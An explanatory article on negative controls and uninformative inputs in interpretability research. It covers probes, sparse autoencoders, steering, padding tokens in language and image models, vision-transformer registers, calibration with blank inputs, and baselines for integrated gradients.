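# Uninformative inputs as negative controls in interpretability research

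## Negative controls and the interpretability methods they test

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Typical findings are that a network classified a photo as a cat because of the ears, or that the middle layers of a language model represent whether a text is positive or negative. Researchers can't check such findings just by looking inside the network, because all they would see is a very long list of numbers, and the methods used to interpret those numbers can produce convincing results even when there is nothing to find. An artifact is a result that comes from the method, the data or the input format rather than from the computation it is supposed to describe.

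A negative control is one way to catch artifacts. The researcher repeats the whole procedure under conditions where the claimed effect should be absent and checks whether the finding still appears. Often the easiest way to do this is to leave the network unchanged and give it a null input, which is an input with the relevant information removed, such as a blank image instead of the photo, a row of padding tokens (filler symbols with no meaning) instead of the text, or a prompt with the key passage deleted.

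### Controls in biology and epidemiology

Laboratory scientists often pair a negative control with a positive control, a run where they already know the effect is present, to show that the procedure can detect it. In *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, Hunter, Koenig and Bind (2025) describe a search for compounds that stop bacteria from building biofilm, a protective structure that can help a colony resist antibiotics. Some wells on the plate get a candidate compound. The negative-control wells get nothing, so biofilm should grow there, and the positive-control wells get an antibiotic that has blocked biofilm completely in the past. If no biofilm grows in the untreated wells, its absence from a candidate's well is not evidence that the candidate works, because the bacteria may have been dead from the start. If biofilm grows despite the antibiotic,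 a candidate's failure to block it is equally uninformative.

A negative control is only useful if it is open to the same errors as the main result. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for epidemiology. The control variable must have no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study, and it must share the sources of bias. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006), a study of 72,527 people aged 65 and over, shows why the second condition matters. During flu season, vaccinated people had 0.56 times the risk of dying that unvaccinated people had, which suggests that the vaccine cut deaths by 44%. But in the months before flu season, when there was almost no flu to prevent, the risk ratio was even lower, at 0.39. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated, and this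 bias was large enough to account for all of the apparent benefit. The vaccine may still have had an effect, but 0.56, compared with a risk ratio of 1, was poor evidence of one.

### The dead salmon

The best-known negative control in brain imaging is a dead salmon. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put the salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to work out what emotion each person must have been feeling.

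The researchers used an ordinary analysis. Functional MRI divides the scanned volume into small blocks called voxels and tracks a signal related to blood oxygen in each one. The researchers tested each voxel separately to see whether the signal was higher while a photograph was showing than during rest. They set the threshold at p < 0.001 and required at least three adjacent voxels to pass. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including several in a cluster inside the brain cavity. The journal article of the same title, by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, also reports a smaller active region in the spinal column.

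At a threshold of p < 0.001, pure noise passes about once in a thousand tests. With 8,064 tests, about eight should pass even if the subject has no brain activity. A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass. Noise in neighbouring voxels also tends to rise and fall together, partly because the standard processing smooths the image. False positives therefore form clusters, and a cluster inside the skull looks much like real brain activity.

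Bennett and colleagues repeated the tests with two standard corrections. One limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive across all the tests. The other limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported positives that are false. No voxel remained significant under either correction, even when the researchers relaxed the limit from 5% to 25%. Every major analysis package included these corrections at the time, but only 193 of the 260 relevant studies that *NeuroImage* published in 2008 had used one.

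The correction removed false positives that came from the number of tests. It would not have helped the flu study, where the error was systematic and more data would only have made the wrong result look more certain. Interpretability has both problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a small imitation of the salmon scan using BERT, a language model, with random weights in place of trained ones. With 300 sentences from film reviews, an uncorrected search still found parts of the network that correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier reading the network's layers did better than chance. A correction for multiple tests should remove the correlations. The harder cases are those where the effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. The correction doesn't help there, because the effect is real but unrelated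 to anything the network learned.

### The methods and how each can mislead

As a network processes an input, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation and written *h*, for each position. In a language model, each position holds a token, which is a word or piece of a word. Researchers must interpret an activation before it can support a claim. Activations also reflect properties of the input that the researcher may not care about, such as its length and layout, and many artifacts arise when researchers attribute a difference between activations to the wrong difference between inputs.

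Attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to an output. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives the example of a heatmap that highlights a cat's ears, leading the viewer to conclude that the ears made the network answer "cat". But a heatmap can follow the outlines in a picture regardless of what the network is doing. Many attribution methods produced heatmaps very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without using the network.

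A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from activations. The usual linear probe computes *w·h + b*, a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant, and classifies by its sign. High accuracy supports the claim that the layer carries the property in readable form, but the accuracy may instead come from something correlated with the property in the data. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about a network's features on a six-step scale and put probes near the bottom, because a network can carry information that it never uses. They add that probes can read a wide range of input properties even from networks with random weights.

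Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't require researchers to name a property in advance. An SAE is a second network that learns to approximate each activation as a sum, *h ≈ c + z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ + …*, where the *D*s are directions from a large learned dictionary, *c* is a fixed offset, and nearly all the strengths *z* are zero on any one input. Each direction is called a dictionary feature, and researchers hope these features are the units the network itself uses to represent things. But an SAE will fit this kind of sum to almost any collection of vectors, and text has patterns of its own. A feature that responds only to French may reflect similarities among French words that would appear in the activations of any network, trained or not.

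In ablation, the researcher replaces all or part of an activation with a reference value, such as zero or an average, and measures how much the model's performance drops. A large drop is evidence that the model depends on what was removed. But performance can also drop because the replacement is off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the later layers processed in training. Ablation can also show that a component matters less than a finding suggested. Shi and colleagues describe neurons that respond to French text in language models of different sizes. Ablating one such neuron raised prediction error by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion.

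Steering changes a model's activations from *h* to *h + αv* as it runs, where *v* is the steering vector and *α* sets the strength. If the model becomes more polite, for example, the researcher may conclude that *v* is the model's direction for politeness. This conclusion can easily be wrong, because adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change what a model writes.

Verbalisers are language models that researchers train or prompt to describe another model's activations in words. A verbaliser can produce a sensible description from the surrounding prompt, or from what would be plausible in most texts, without using the activation. If it outputs that the model is thinking about a bridge, this doesn't establish that the activation contained something about a bridge. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes the more general problem that many plausible explanations written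 by language models can fit the same behaviour.

### Four things to empty

All seven terms describe parts of a procedure that has an input, a network and a way of drawing a conclusion. A researcher can remove the information from different parts of the procedure, and the choice of part determines which mistake the control can catch.

Emptying the input while keeping the network, labels and method the same tests whether a finding depends on the content it is supposedly about. Suppose a verbaliser describes a passage as an argument about taxes. If it gives the same description after the researcher deletes the passage, the description cannot have come from the passage. The test is simple in principle but harder in practice, because no blank input is neutral in every respect.

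With null labels, the researcher keeps the inputs intact, shuffles the labels and refits everything, to test whether the fitting would find something in any set of labels. This is a serious concern for probes. A linear probe on activations with 4,096 entries can usually separate 300 examples perfectly into two randomly assigned groups, so a perfect score on the training examples is no evidence that the probe has found anything real. Shuffled labels can also check interventions. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a study of models' explanations of their own behaviour that put a direction fitted to shuffled labels through the same estimation and intervention as the real one, to see whether the fitting alone could produce the effect.

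A null network has the same architecture as the trained network but random weights. Researchers give it the real inputs to check whether a finding depends on training. The dead salmon was a control of this type, since the photographs were real but the subject had no brain activity. Leavitt and Morcos recount that many attribution methods failed this check, producing nearly identical heatmaps after researchers had reset every weight in the network. Many also failed a second check, which used a network trained on shuffled labels. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the two checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless for the task at hand. Randomizing every weight is also a coarse control. Researchers can instead reset a single block of the network or use a half-trained copy, and they can make the comparison a formal statistical test.

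Researchers can also test the direction used for steering, and for some kinds of ablation, by replacing it with a random vector of the same size and checking whether the behaviour changes just as much. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares three kinds of random vector. The first is drawn evenly from all directions and matches the real vector only in size. It is easy to outperform, because most such directions have little to do with how the network's activations normally vary. The second stays within the eight directions along which activations vary most. The third is built like the steering vector itself, which is the average difference in activations between paired examples that differ in the property. The random version flips the sign of each difference with 50% probability before averaging, so the data and arithmetic are the same but the property should cancel out. This third control is the most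 demanding in theory, but it can still point partly along the real steering vector.

These controls cannot replace one another. For example, a probe that has learned the length of a review instead of its sentiment would easily pass the shuffled-label control, because length predicts the true labels but not the shuffled ones. Only a control that changes the inputs would expose the problem.

### A worked example: the sentiment probe

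In a hypothetical case, a researcher has a large set of prompts, each containing a film's title, the website a review came from, the review itself, and a closing request for a verdict. Half the reviews are positive and half are negative. The researcher trains a probe to classify the reviews from the activations of one layer. On 1,000 new prompts, the probe is right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result alone does not establish that the layer represents the sentiment of the review.

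Now the researcher deletes the review from every prompt, keeps the rest, and repeats the whole procedure, training included. The probe scores 65%.

The probe still scores 15 points above chance with the reviews removed, so the positive and negative prompts must still differ somehow. If the emptied prompts were all identical, their activations would be too, and the probe would give the same answer every time, scoring exactly 50% on a balanced test. Perhaps the difference is in the titles, since some films are widely loved, or perhaps most of the negative reviews came from one website. If the researcher replaced each word with a padding token instead of cutting the review out, the prompt also preserves the review's length, and unhappy reviewers may write more. Luck could explain the extra points only in a small test. Random guessing would get at least 13 out of 20 right about 13% of the time,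 but with 1,000 prompts chance typically moves the score by a point or two.

The 80% should therefore be compared with 65% as well as 50%, because a probe that never had the review can achieve half of the 30-point lead over guessing. If a probe answers a share *k* of the prompts correctly without guessing and guesses the rest, its accuracy is *k + (1 − k)/2*. An accuracy of 80% then means *k* = 60%, and 65% means *k* = 30%.

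The two scores show that the review adds 15 points to what the rest of the prompt already reveals. They don't show that the review text accounts for only the other half of the original probe's performance, because that probe may have ignored titles and websites and got its whole 80% from the reviews, or it may have relied heavily on the titles and websites. Any stronger claim needs another experiment, such as attaching positive reviews to the titles and websites that usually go with negative ones. A positive control would also help. If the probe does no better than 65% on reviews that contain little more than "I hated every minute", something is wrong with the set-up, and the original scores provide little evidence about sentiment either way.

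The same problem occurs in real studies. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs trained on a network that had learned chess from written records of games. At the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, SAE features still scored 0.52 at reconstructing the position. Many pieces were still on their starting squares, which can be guessed without any knowledge of the game. When the researchers masked the starting squares, the score fell to 0.01.

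*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) kept the content of prompts and changed their form. Earlier researchers had trained probes to tell whether a language model was facing a test or an ordinary user, and took high accuracy as evidence that the model represents the difference. Devbunova first matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and user prompts, which originally had medians of 248 and 113 characters. The probe then labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions as evaluation and none of the user prompts. When Devbunova rewrote the user prompts in benchmark format, for instance as multiple-choice questions, the same probe labelled 94.5% of them as evaluation, which showed that it had been relying on layout. Training on a mixture that broke the link between layout and label reduced the error to 7.2%, which Devbunova takes as a sign that the probe had now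 learned the context itself. But all the user prompts came from one collection of chatbot conversations, and none of the evaluation prompts did, so the improved probe may have learned to recognise the collection instead.

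## What makes an input uninformative

In the sentiment example, deleting the reviews left the titles and websites in place, and the probe still scored 65%. A null input also has to resemble a real one in every way except the missing content, so a completely empty input may not work either. Any other difference could be what changes the result.

An ideal null input would meet three conditions:

- It is empty, meaning that it carries no information about the concept in the claim. Someone who saw only the emptied inputs could not guess the labels better than chance.
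- It is matched, meaning that it has the same format and length as the real input.
- It is ordinary, meaning that the model processes it much as it processes the inputs it met in training. An input that fails this condition is off-distribution.

Whether an input is uninformative depends on the claim being tested. Shuffling the words of a review destroys its grammar, so the shuffled review is a good negative control for a claim about syntax. It works badly for a claim about sentiment, because words like "boring" and "masterpiece" remain. All the common uninformative inputs have some weakness of this kind.

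| Blank | Empty? | Matched? | Ordinary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty string | Yes | No, the prompt gets shorter | Sometimes; a form with an unfilled slot is unusual text |
| "N/A" | Usually, though it can also mean "no answer" | It fits the slot but is short | Yes, in forms and tables |
| Row of padding tokens | Yes, apart from length | Only if the model processes them | Rarely in language models, often in image generators |
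| Row of mask tokens | Yes, apart from length | Yes | Only in models trained with masks, and then mostly a few at a time |
| Shuffled words | No, for most claims about meaning | Yes | No |
| Black image | Not for claims about darkness or black objects | Yes | Rarely |
| Grey image | Not for claims about colour or fog | Yes | Rarely |
| Random noise | Yes, for most claims | Yes, in size | No, photographs have smooth areas |

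An input that looks blank to a person may not be neutral to a network. Many image models first subtract the average colour of their training pictures, which turns a mid-grey image into numbers near zero and a black image into clearly negative numbers. Researchers face the same choice between blank inputs when they pick baselines for attribution methods, or blank images to give to models that answer questions about pictures.

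### Padding in language models

Padding tokens seem like the safest blank input for text because they exist only to fill space. Software often runs several prompts at once and pads the shorter ones because all must be the same length. Language models then normally use a mask to exclude the padding from attention, the operation that moves information between positions.

Padding is a problematic blank whether or not it is masked. A prompt with masked padding is effectively a shorter prompt, so it doesn't match the length of the prompt it is compared with. Without the mask, the length is right, but the model has to process padding tokens, which it hardly ever did in training.

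Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) measured how much the second problem matters in *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*. They put between 1 and 128 unmasked padding tokens in front of ordinary prompts to ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and compared the activations with those from the same prompts without padding. They averaged cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, over all layers and 128 prompts. Similarity dropped sharply in both Llama 2 models and the two smallest Qwen models, and much less in the others.

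Text quality followed a similar pattern. On another 128 questions, four or more padding tokens drastically reduced it in both Llama 2 models and in Qwen-1.8B. The Gemma models maintained their quality at every length and sometimes scored slightly higher. When asked "Are you a human?", the smaller Llama 2 model gave a sensible answer with four padding tokens, no answer with eight, and a string of fragments and digits with sixteen.

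The prompts in this experiment were complete, so the damage came entirely from the added padding. A researcher who replaced a passage with unmasked padding in one of the fragile models could see a finding disappear only because the model had stopped working normally. It is also easy to leave padding unmasked by accident. Himelstein and colleagues point out that omitting the mask in a widely used software library makes the model treat padding as real input. Some set-ups also reuse the end-of-text token as padding, and that token has its own meaning.

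Padding can also carry information by design. Masked diffusion language models write by filling in a fixed number of masked positions, and during training their developers pad short answers to a common length. *VoidPadding* (2026) describes how the models learn from this padding roughly how long an answer should be, and its method uses that signal to add positions when there are too few. Padding in such a model is therefore informative for claims about answer length.

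### Padding in image generators

In a text-to-image model, a text encoder turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors, and a diffusion model uses them to turn noise into a picture over many steps. These models usually pad the prompt to a fixed length and don't mask the padding, so it can affect the picture.

Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025), in *Padding Tone*, tested whether it does in six models. They wrote 500 new prompts with the help of a language model and generated ten images per prompt from different random seeds, giving 5,000 images for each condition and model. To remove information from part of a prompt, they needed vectors encoded without that prompt, because ordinary padding is encoded together with the prompt and can pick up some of its content. They got these vectors by encoding a prompt made entirely of padding, and called them clean pads.

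They then made pictures from two mixtures. The first kept the vectors for the prompt's words and replaced the padding with clean pads. The second kept the original padding and replaced the words. If padding carries no information about the prompt, the first mixture should give the usual pictures and the second should give pictures unrelated to the prompt. A third set of pictures, made from clean pads alone, served as a negative control.

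The study used two scores. The CLIP score uses a separate model to rate how well a picture fits a text. KID (Kernel Inception Distance) measures how far a set of pictures is from the set made with the full prompt, so lower is closer. The KID results, reported for five of the models, were:

| Model | Text encoder during image training | Words with clean pads | Original padding alone |
|---|---|---|---|
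| Stable Diffusion 2 | Frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX | Frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | Trained | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | Trained | 7.37 | 0.48 |

In the models with frozen encoders, replacing the padding made almost no difference. Measured by CLIP score, pictures made from the original padding alone fit the prompt hardly better than pictures made from clean pads. In LLaMA-UNet, by contrast, the padding alone gave pictures much closer to the normal ones than the words alone did, and those pictures also fit the prompt better.

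The likely reason is that a frozen encoder cannot learn from the image training to store useful information in the padding, while an encoder trained together with the image generator can. This explanation rests on only two trained encoders, but a further test supports it. LLaMA-UNet adapts an existing language model by adding a small set of trained weights, and when the researchers reduced the strength of those weights, fewer padding positions carried content. Most of the content was also in padding positions close to the prompt. The first fifth of the padding scored 0.30 on CLIP, the second 0.23 and the third 0.17.

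Padding that carries no information when it leaves the text encoder can still gain information in the diffusion model. In Stable Diffusion 2 and XL, the diffusion model uses the text vectors without changing them. In FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3, text and image positions share one attention operation and both change at every layer, so the model can write information into the padding while generating the image.

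To test this in FLUX, the researchers ran the real prompt and an all-padding prompt side by side and swapped in clean pads before every attention block at every step. Pictures made using only the original padding scored 0.22 for fit to the prompt, compared with 0.33 for the full prompt and 0.10 for clean pads. Their similarity to the normal pictures was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for clean pads. For a prompt about a raccoon napping in a cozy living room, the picture made using only the padding had a cozy style but matched the rest of the description poorly.

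More recent work found the same thing in tokens that mark the format of a chat. Qwen-Image wraps each prompt in a template and passes five of the template's tokens to the diffusion model, placed after the prompt's own tokens. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, replaced the vectors for these five tokens with an average over 100 other prompts. The picture usually stayed almost the same, with a median similarity of 0.99, so the vectors held little information about the prompt when they entered the diffusion model.

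A researcher who checked only the encoder's output would have classed the template tokens as uninformative, but inside the diffusion model they came to hold the object's identity. Blocking them from taking in information from the image made the object disappear within the first two blocks of layers, while blocking them from the prompt's words changed little. The words had apparently shaped the image positions first, and the template tokens had then picked up the object's identity from those positions.

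Prompts with no content have a similar problem. *Seg4Diff* (2025) reports that, when a model generates a picture from an empty prompt, individual padding tokens still line up with distinct regions of the picture. This alignment can't come from the prompt, so it must reflect the picture the model is making.

Changing the padding can itself disrupt a model. *VSF* (2025) describes a method for keeping unwanted things out of generated pictures, which works partly by flipping the sign of some text vectors. Flipping the padding's vectors as well made the pictures much worse, possibly because the models, which routinely process normal padding, had never processed the flipped values.

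### Blank patches that hold the whole picture

A blank region inside a real picture raises the same issue. A vision transformer divides an image into small squares, called patches, and computes an activation for each. Most also have a class token, an extra position that summarizes the whole image. A patch of clear sky contains almost no information about the rest of the picture, so its activation might look like a natural null.

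Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that the activations at a patch of plain background can be among the most informative in the network. In the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained on images without labels, about 2% of patches had activation vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These patches looked very similar to their neighbours, and many were in plain background.

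The researchers trained simple classifiers on the activation of a single patch. In a test of identifying aircraft types, accuracy was 17.1% with an ordinary patch, 79.1% with a patch that had a long activation, and 87.3% with the class token. The patches with long activations held less local information. Classifiers identified a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time for ordinary patches and 22.8% for those with long activations. The researchers concluded that the network learns to reuse patches with little content to store information about the whole image.

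They proposed adding registers, extra positions with no image content, where the network could store this information instead. The long activations then disappeared from the patches. But Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, found that registers don't make the background uninformative again. They looked for the patch whose activation was most similar to the class token, which summarizes the image. That patch fell inside the box around the main object in 42.7% of images in a standard vision transformer, and in 41.5% with registers. They also removed patches from the input image, starting with those most similar to the class token, and accuracy didn't fall even with more than half the patches gone. The pixels in those patches had almost no effect on the answer, even though the patches' activations closely matched the class token.

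Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the long activations to a small set of neurons. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, looked for an earlier cause. In a smaller DINOv2 model, the affected patches began taking an unusually large share of their information from the class token around layers 13 to 15, and their activations grew sharply only around layer 17. When the researchers blocked this route, the average length of these activations fell by 76%, from 523 to 124, while that of ordinary background patches barely changed, from 54 to 49. This is good evidence that the class token is a major cause, but 124 is still more than twice the ordinary length, so it may not be the only one.

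The effect varies between models, so researchers have to check the one they are using. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026), a reproduction, confirmed that the unusual patches in the largest DINOv2 were about 2.5 times as likely as normal ones to lie in areas with little information. It also found long activations in some small models, which the original account did not predict, and none in the first version of DINO.

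An input works as a control only if every part that could supply the information has been emptied. The activation at a blank patch is not a null if the aircraft is elsewhere in the picture, and the same caution applies to patches that a researcher has blacked out. In language models that process text from left to right, a blank can take in information from a passage only if the blank comes after the passage.

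### What the model supplies by itself

When a null input is completely empty, the model still produces an output, which reflects whatever the model tends to do without guidance. For example, Li and colleagues found that Qwen-Image draws a generic portrait of a person when given an empty prompt. They suggest that this is because people are so common in captioned photographs.

Language models also have defaults. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave several models minimal prompts with no topic and categorized what they wrote. GPT-OSS produced programming content 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Llama's most frequent category was literary writing, at 9.1%, while Qwen often produced multiple-choice questions. If an interpretability method reports "programming" when GPT-OSS gets a blank prompt, that may be an accurate description of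 the model's activity, but it would be a mistake to attribute the programming to the prompt.

Researchers have used blanks to measure such defaults and correct for them. The approach goes back to *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021), which tested GPT-3 as a classifier by giving it a few labelled examples followed by a new text, then comparing the probabilities of the possible labels. With one negative and one positive film review as examples and "N/A" as the new text, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, when ideally it would have been 50%.

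Their correction divides each label's probability by the probability it gets on the blank:

*corrected score for a label = probability on the real text ÷ probability on the blank*

If a review gets 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative", the corrected scores are 0.60 ÷ 0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40 ÷ 0.382 = 1.05, so the answer changes to "Negative". With the correction, a review counts as positive only if "Positive" gets more than 61.8%. Across the tasks tested, the correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

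The default output depends on both the model and the prompt. GPT-3 favoured labels that were common or came last in the prompt's examples, and words that were frequent in its training data. With four examples, changing only their order could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. A blank input therefore has to go into exactly the same prompt as the real text, because a different prompt would have a different default.

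Later work found cases where "N/A" works poorly as an uninformative input. In some tasks, the model must judge whether one text answers or follows from another. If both texts are "N/A", they are identical, and according to *Batch Calibration* (2023) the model leans towards saying that one follows from the other. Each "N/A" may be uninformative alone, but the model is judging the relationship between them. Using random words for both texts also failed on a question-answering task of this kind.

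One response is to use real texts. In *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023) treated the blank as one way to estimate the model's prior, the probability it gives each label before taking the text into account. They instead averaged the model's probabilities over unlabelled texts from the task. On four classification tasks with GPT-2 XL, this worked better than artificial blanks and needed only a few dozen texts. Each text is matched and ordinary. None is empty, but their contents should roughly cancel out in the average. This depends on knowing the mix of labels. If most of the texts are positive reviews, the average will lean positive, and a correction that assumed an even split would remove some real signal.

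A model's defaults can also contain the very thing a researcher is looking for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 language models that researchers had fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on narrow material such as false facts about baking cakes or risky financial advice. They ran each model and the version from before fine-tuning on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. At each of the first five tokens, they computed the average difference:

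*d = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)*

The difference *d* was related to cakes even though the text was not. When the researchers inserted *d* into another prompt, the words that one baking model predicted included "culinary" and "masterful". Steering the models with *d* made them write text that resembled the fine-tuning material.

An AI agent that had these results and could ask the models five questions identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could ask fifty questions but had no access to the activations did so in 39%. The researchers think the models had overfitted, because a model trained only on examples about one subject can reduce its errors by always representing that subject. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace, and broad training for chat left little or none.

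Ordinary web text is an excellent null input for testing a claim about cakes because it doesn't contain the concept, has a normal format, and is common in the models' training data. However, a method that reports "baking" on this text could still be correctly describing the model, even though the text isn't about baking. To find the source of the report, a researcher can run the same text through the model from before fine-tuning. If "baking" disappears, it came from fine-tuning. If it remains, it came from the method or from something already in the model before fine-tuning.

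### Choosing a blank

What a researcher should remove from an input depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a probe detects the sentiment of a review, the researcher should remove the review and keep everything else. To check whether the emptied inputs still carry information about the labels, they can train a simple classifier on basic properties, such as length, and see whether it predicts the labels. They can count tokens to check whether the emptied inputs match the real ones in length. To check whether the emptied inputs are ordinary for the model, they can compare the size of the activations, and the model's errors in predicting the surrounding text, with those for real inputs.

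An off-distribution blank can make a control too easy to pass. In the sentiment example, suppose the researcher replaces the review with unmasked padding and the probe's score falls from 80% to 50%. The drop would make the review look responsible for the whole result, even though the padding may have disrupted the model so badly that the probe couldn't use the titles and websites either. The researcher could catch this by comparing the 50% with the 65% the probe scored when the review was deleted.

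He, Long and Roy (2024), in *Prompt-Based Bias Calibration for Better Zero/Few-Shot Learning of Language Models*, tried to find meaningless inputs that models would treat as ordinary text. They had GPT-4 write many candidates, then used another language model to estimate how naturally the rest of the prompt followed each one. "This is an example sentence." scored 0.9996, while a row of slashes scored 0.0008. They kept the more natural inputs and averaged over them to avoid depending on one bad choice. They also warn that null text differs from neutral text. A review that calls a film average is neutral, but it still expresses a sentiment.

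Zhao and colleagues compared eight single blanks, and their results show how much the choice can matter. Accuracy after correction, in percent, was:

| Blank | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.5 | 48.5 |
| "the" | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| Empty string | 72.9 | 64.7 |
| "N/A" | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| Mask token | 74.5 | 63.8 |
| "abc" | 77.5 | 57.3 |
| Gibberish (two strings) | 79.3 and 78.4 | 64.5 and 65.5 |
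| "the man." | 79.4 | 62.0 |
| Average of "N/A", mask token and empty string | 79.0 | 66.5 |

Correcting with any of the uninformative inputs worked better than no correction, but "abc" did well on film reviews and worst of the inputs on news. Averaging three of the inputs worked better on both tasks than using any one of the three alone. The news result slightly overstates the benefit of averaging, because the researchers chose this combination for having the best result on news. They did not use the film reviews to choose it.

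Using several uninformative inputs helps only if they have different weaknesses. "N/A" and random words both failed on the question-answering task, so adding more of either would not have revealed the error. For the sentiment probe, a researcher could delete the review, replace it with a cookery passage of the same length, and swap reviews at random between prompts. Deletion changes the length, the cookery passage changes the subject, and the swapped reviews are ordinary inputs but carry sentiment about other films.

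Averaging over the blanks makes sense when correcting a model's default, but in a control, reporting each result separately is better. If the probe scores about 65% with all three blanks, the score probably doesn't depend on a quirk of one of them. If it scores 65% with deletion and 72% with the cookery passages, the first explanation to suspect is length, which the passages preserve and deletion doesn't.

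## Baselines in attribution methods

Researchers also use blank inputs inside interpretability methods, where the choice of blank affects every result. An attribution score measures a contribution, which only makes sense relative to an alternative. To claim that the ears in an image made a network output "cat", a researcher needs some idea of what the network would have output without them. Many attribution methods estimate this using a baseline, a reference input chosen to contain nothing relevant.

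Missing features are hard to represent in a network's input. Removing the ears from a photo can't leave a hole, because the network requires a number for every pixel and every number is some colour. Methods such as LIME, which hide parts of an input and measure how the output changes, also have to fill the gap with something. Researchers who remove activations inside a network face the same problem.

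### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced integrated gradients, one of the most widely used methods with a baseline. A simpler method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when an input changes slightly. But the gradient can be zero for an input that matters a great deal. The paper's example is *f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)*, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This function rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, which suggests that *x* has no influence, even though the output would be 0 if *x* were 0.

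Integrated gradients avoids this by starting at the baseline *x′*, moving in a straight line to the real input *x*, and averaging the gradient along the way. The score for pixel *i* is:

*IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα*

Here *F* is the network's score for one answer, and *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by 2, the difference between the input and the baseline, gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

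This is an instance of a property called completeness. The scores of all the pixels always add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline:

*sum of all IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)*

The scores add up to the total change in output because they divide up the small changes along the line from the baseline to the input. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly the right total, and using more steps if they don't.

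"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" suggests a black image as the baseline for image networks. The suggestion is based on how people assign blame, which is by comparing an outcome with what would have happened without the supposed cause. The baseline should therefore produce a neutral prediction, with a score near zero, so that the pixel scores add up to approximately the network's output for the real image.

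The baseline should contain no signal, in addition to scoring near zero. Someone could alter a photo of a microscope very slightly so that the network gives "elephant" a score of zero, but attributions measured against that photo would partly reflect the microscope. A black image and an image of random noise both contain no signal, but "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" notes that black may give cleaner pictures of edges.

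For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" uses an all-zero embedding as the baseline. An embedding is the vector that represents a word when it enters the network. No real word has an all-zero embedding, so this baseline is not a valid input. The paper's justification is that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero represents the limit of unimportance.

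### A worked example

The function *f(x₁, x₂) = x₁·x₂* shows how much attributions depend on the baseline. At the point (1, 1), its output is 1.

With the baseline (0, 0), *x₁* and *x₂* rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each input is the current value of the other, which averages 0.5 along the line, so each input gets an attribution of 0.5.

With the baseline (1, 0), *x₁* stays at 1. Its difference from the baseline is zero, so its score is zero. The gradient for *x₂* equals *x₁*, which is always 1, so *x₂* gets a score of 1.

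| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score for *x₁* | Score for *x₂* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both of the first two results are valid. If both inputs were absent to begin with, they share the credit, and if *x₁* was already present, *x₂* gets all of it. Completeness can't show which baseline is right, because both sets of scores add up to 1. Nor can the recommended check for a neutral prediction, because the output is 0 at both baselines.

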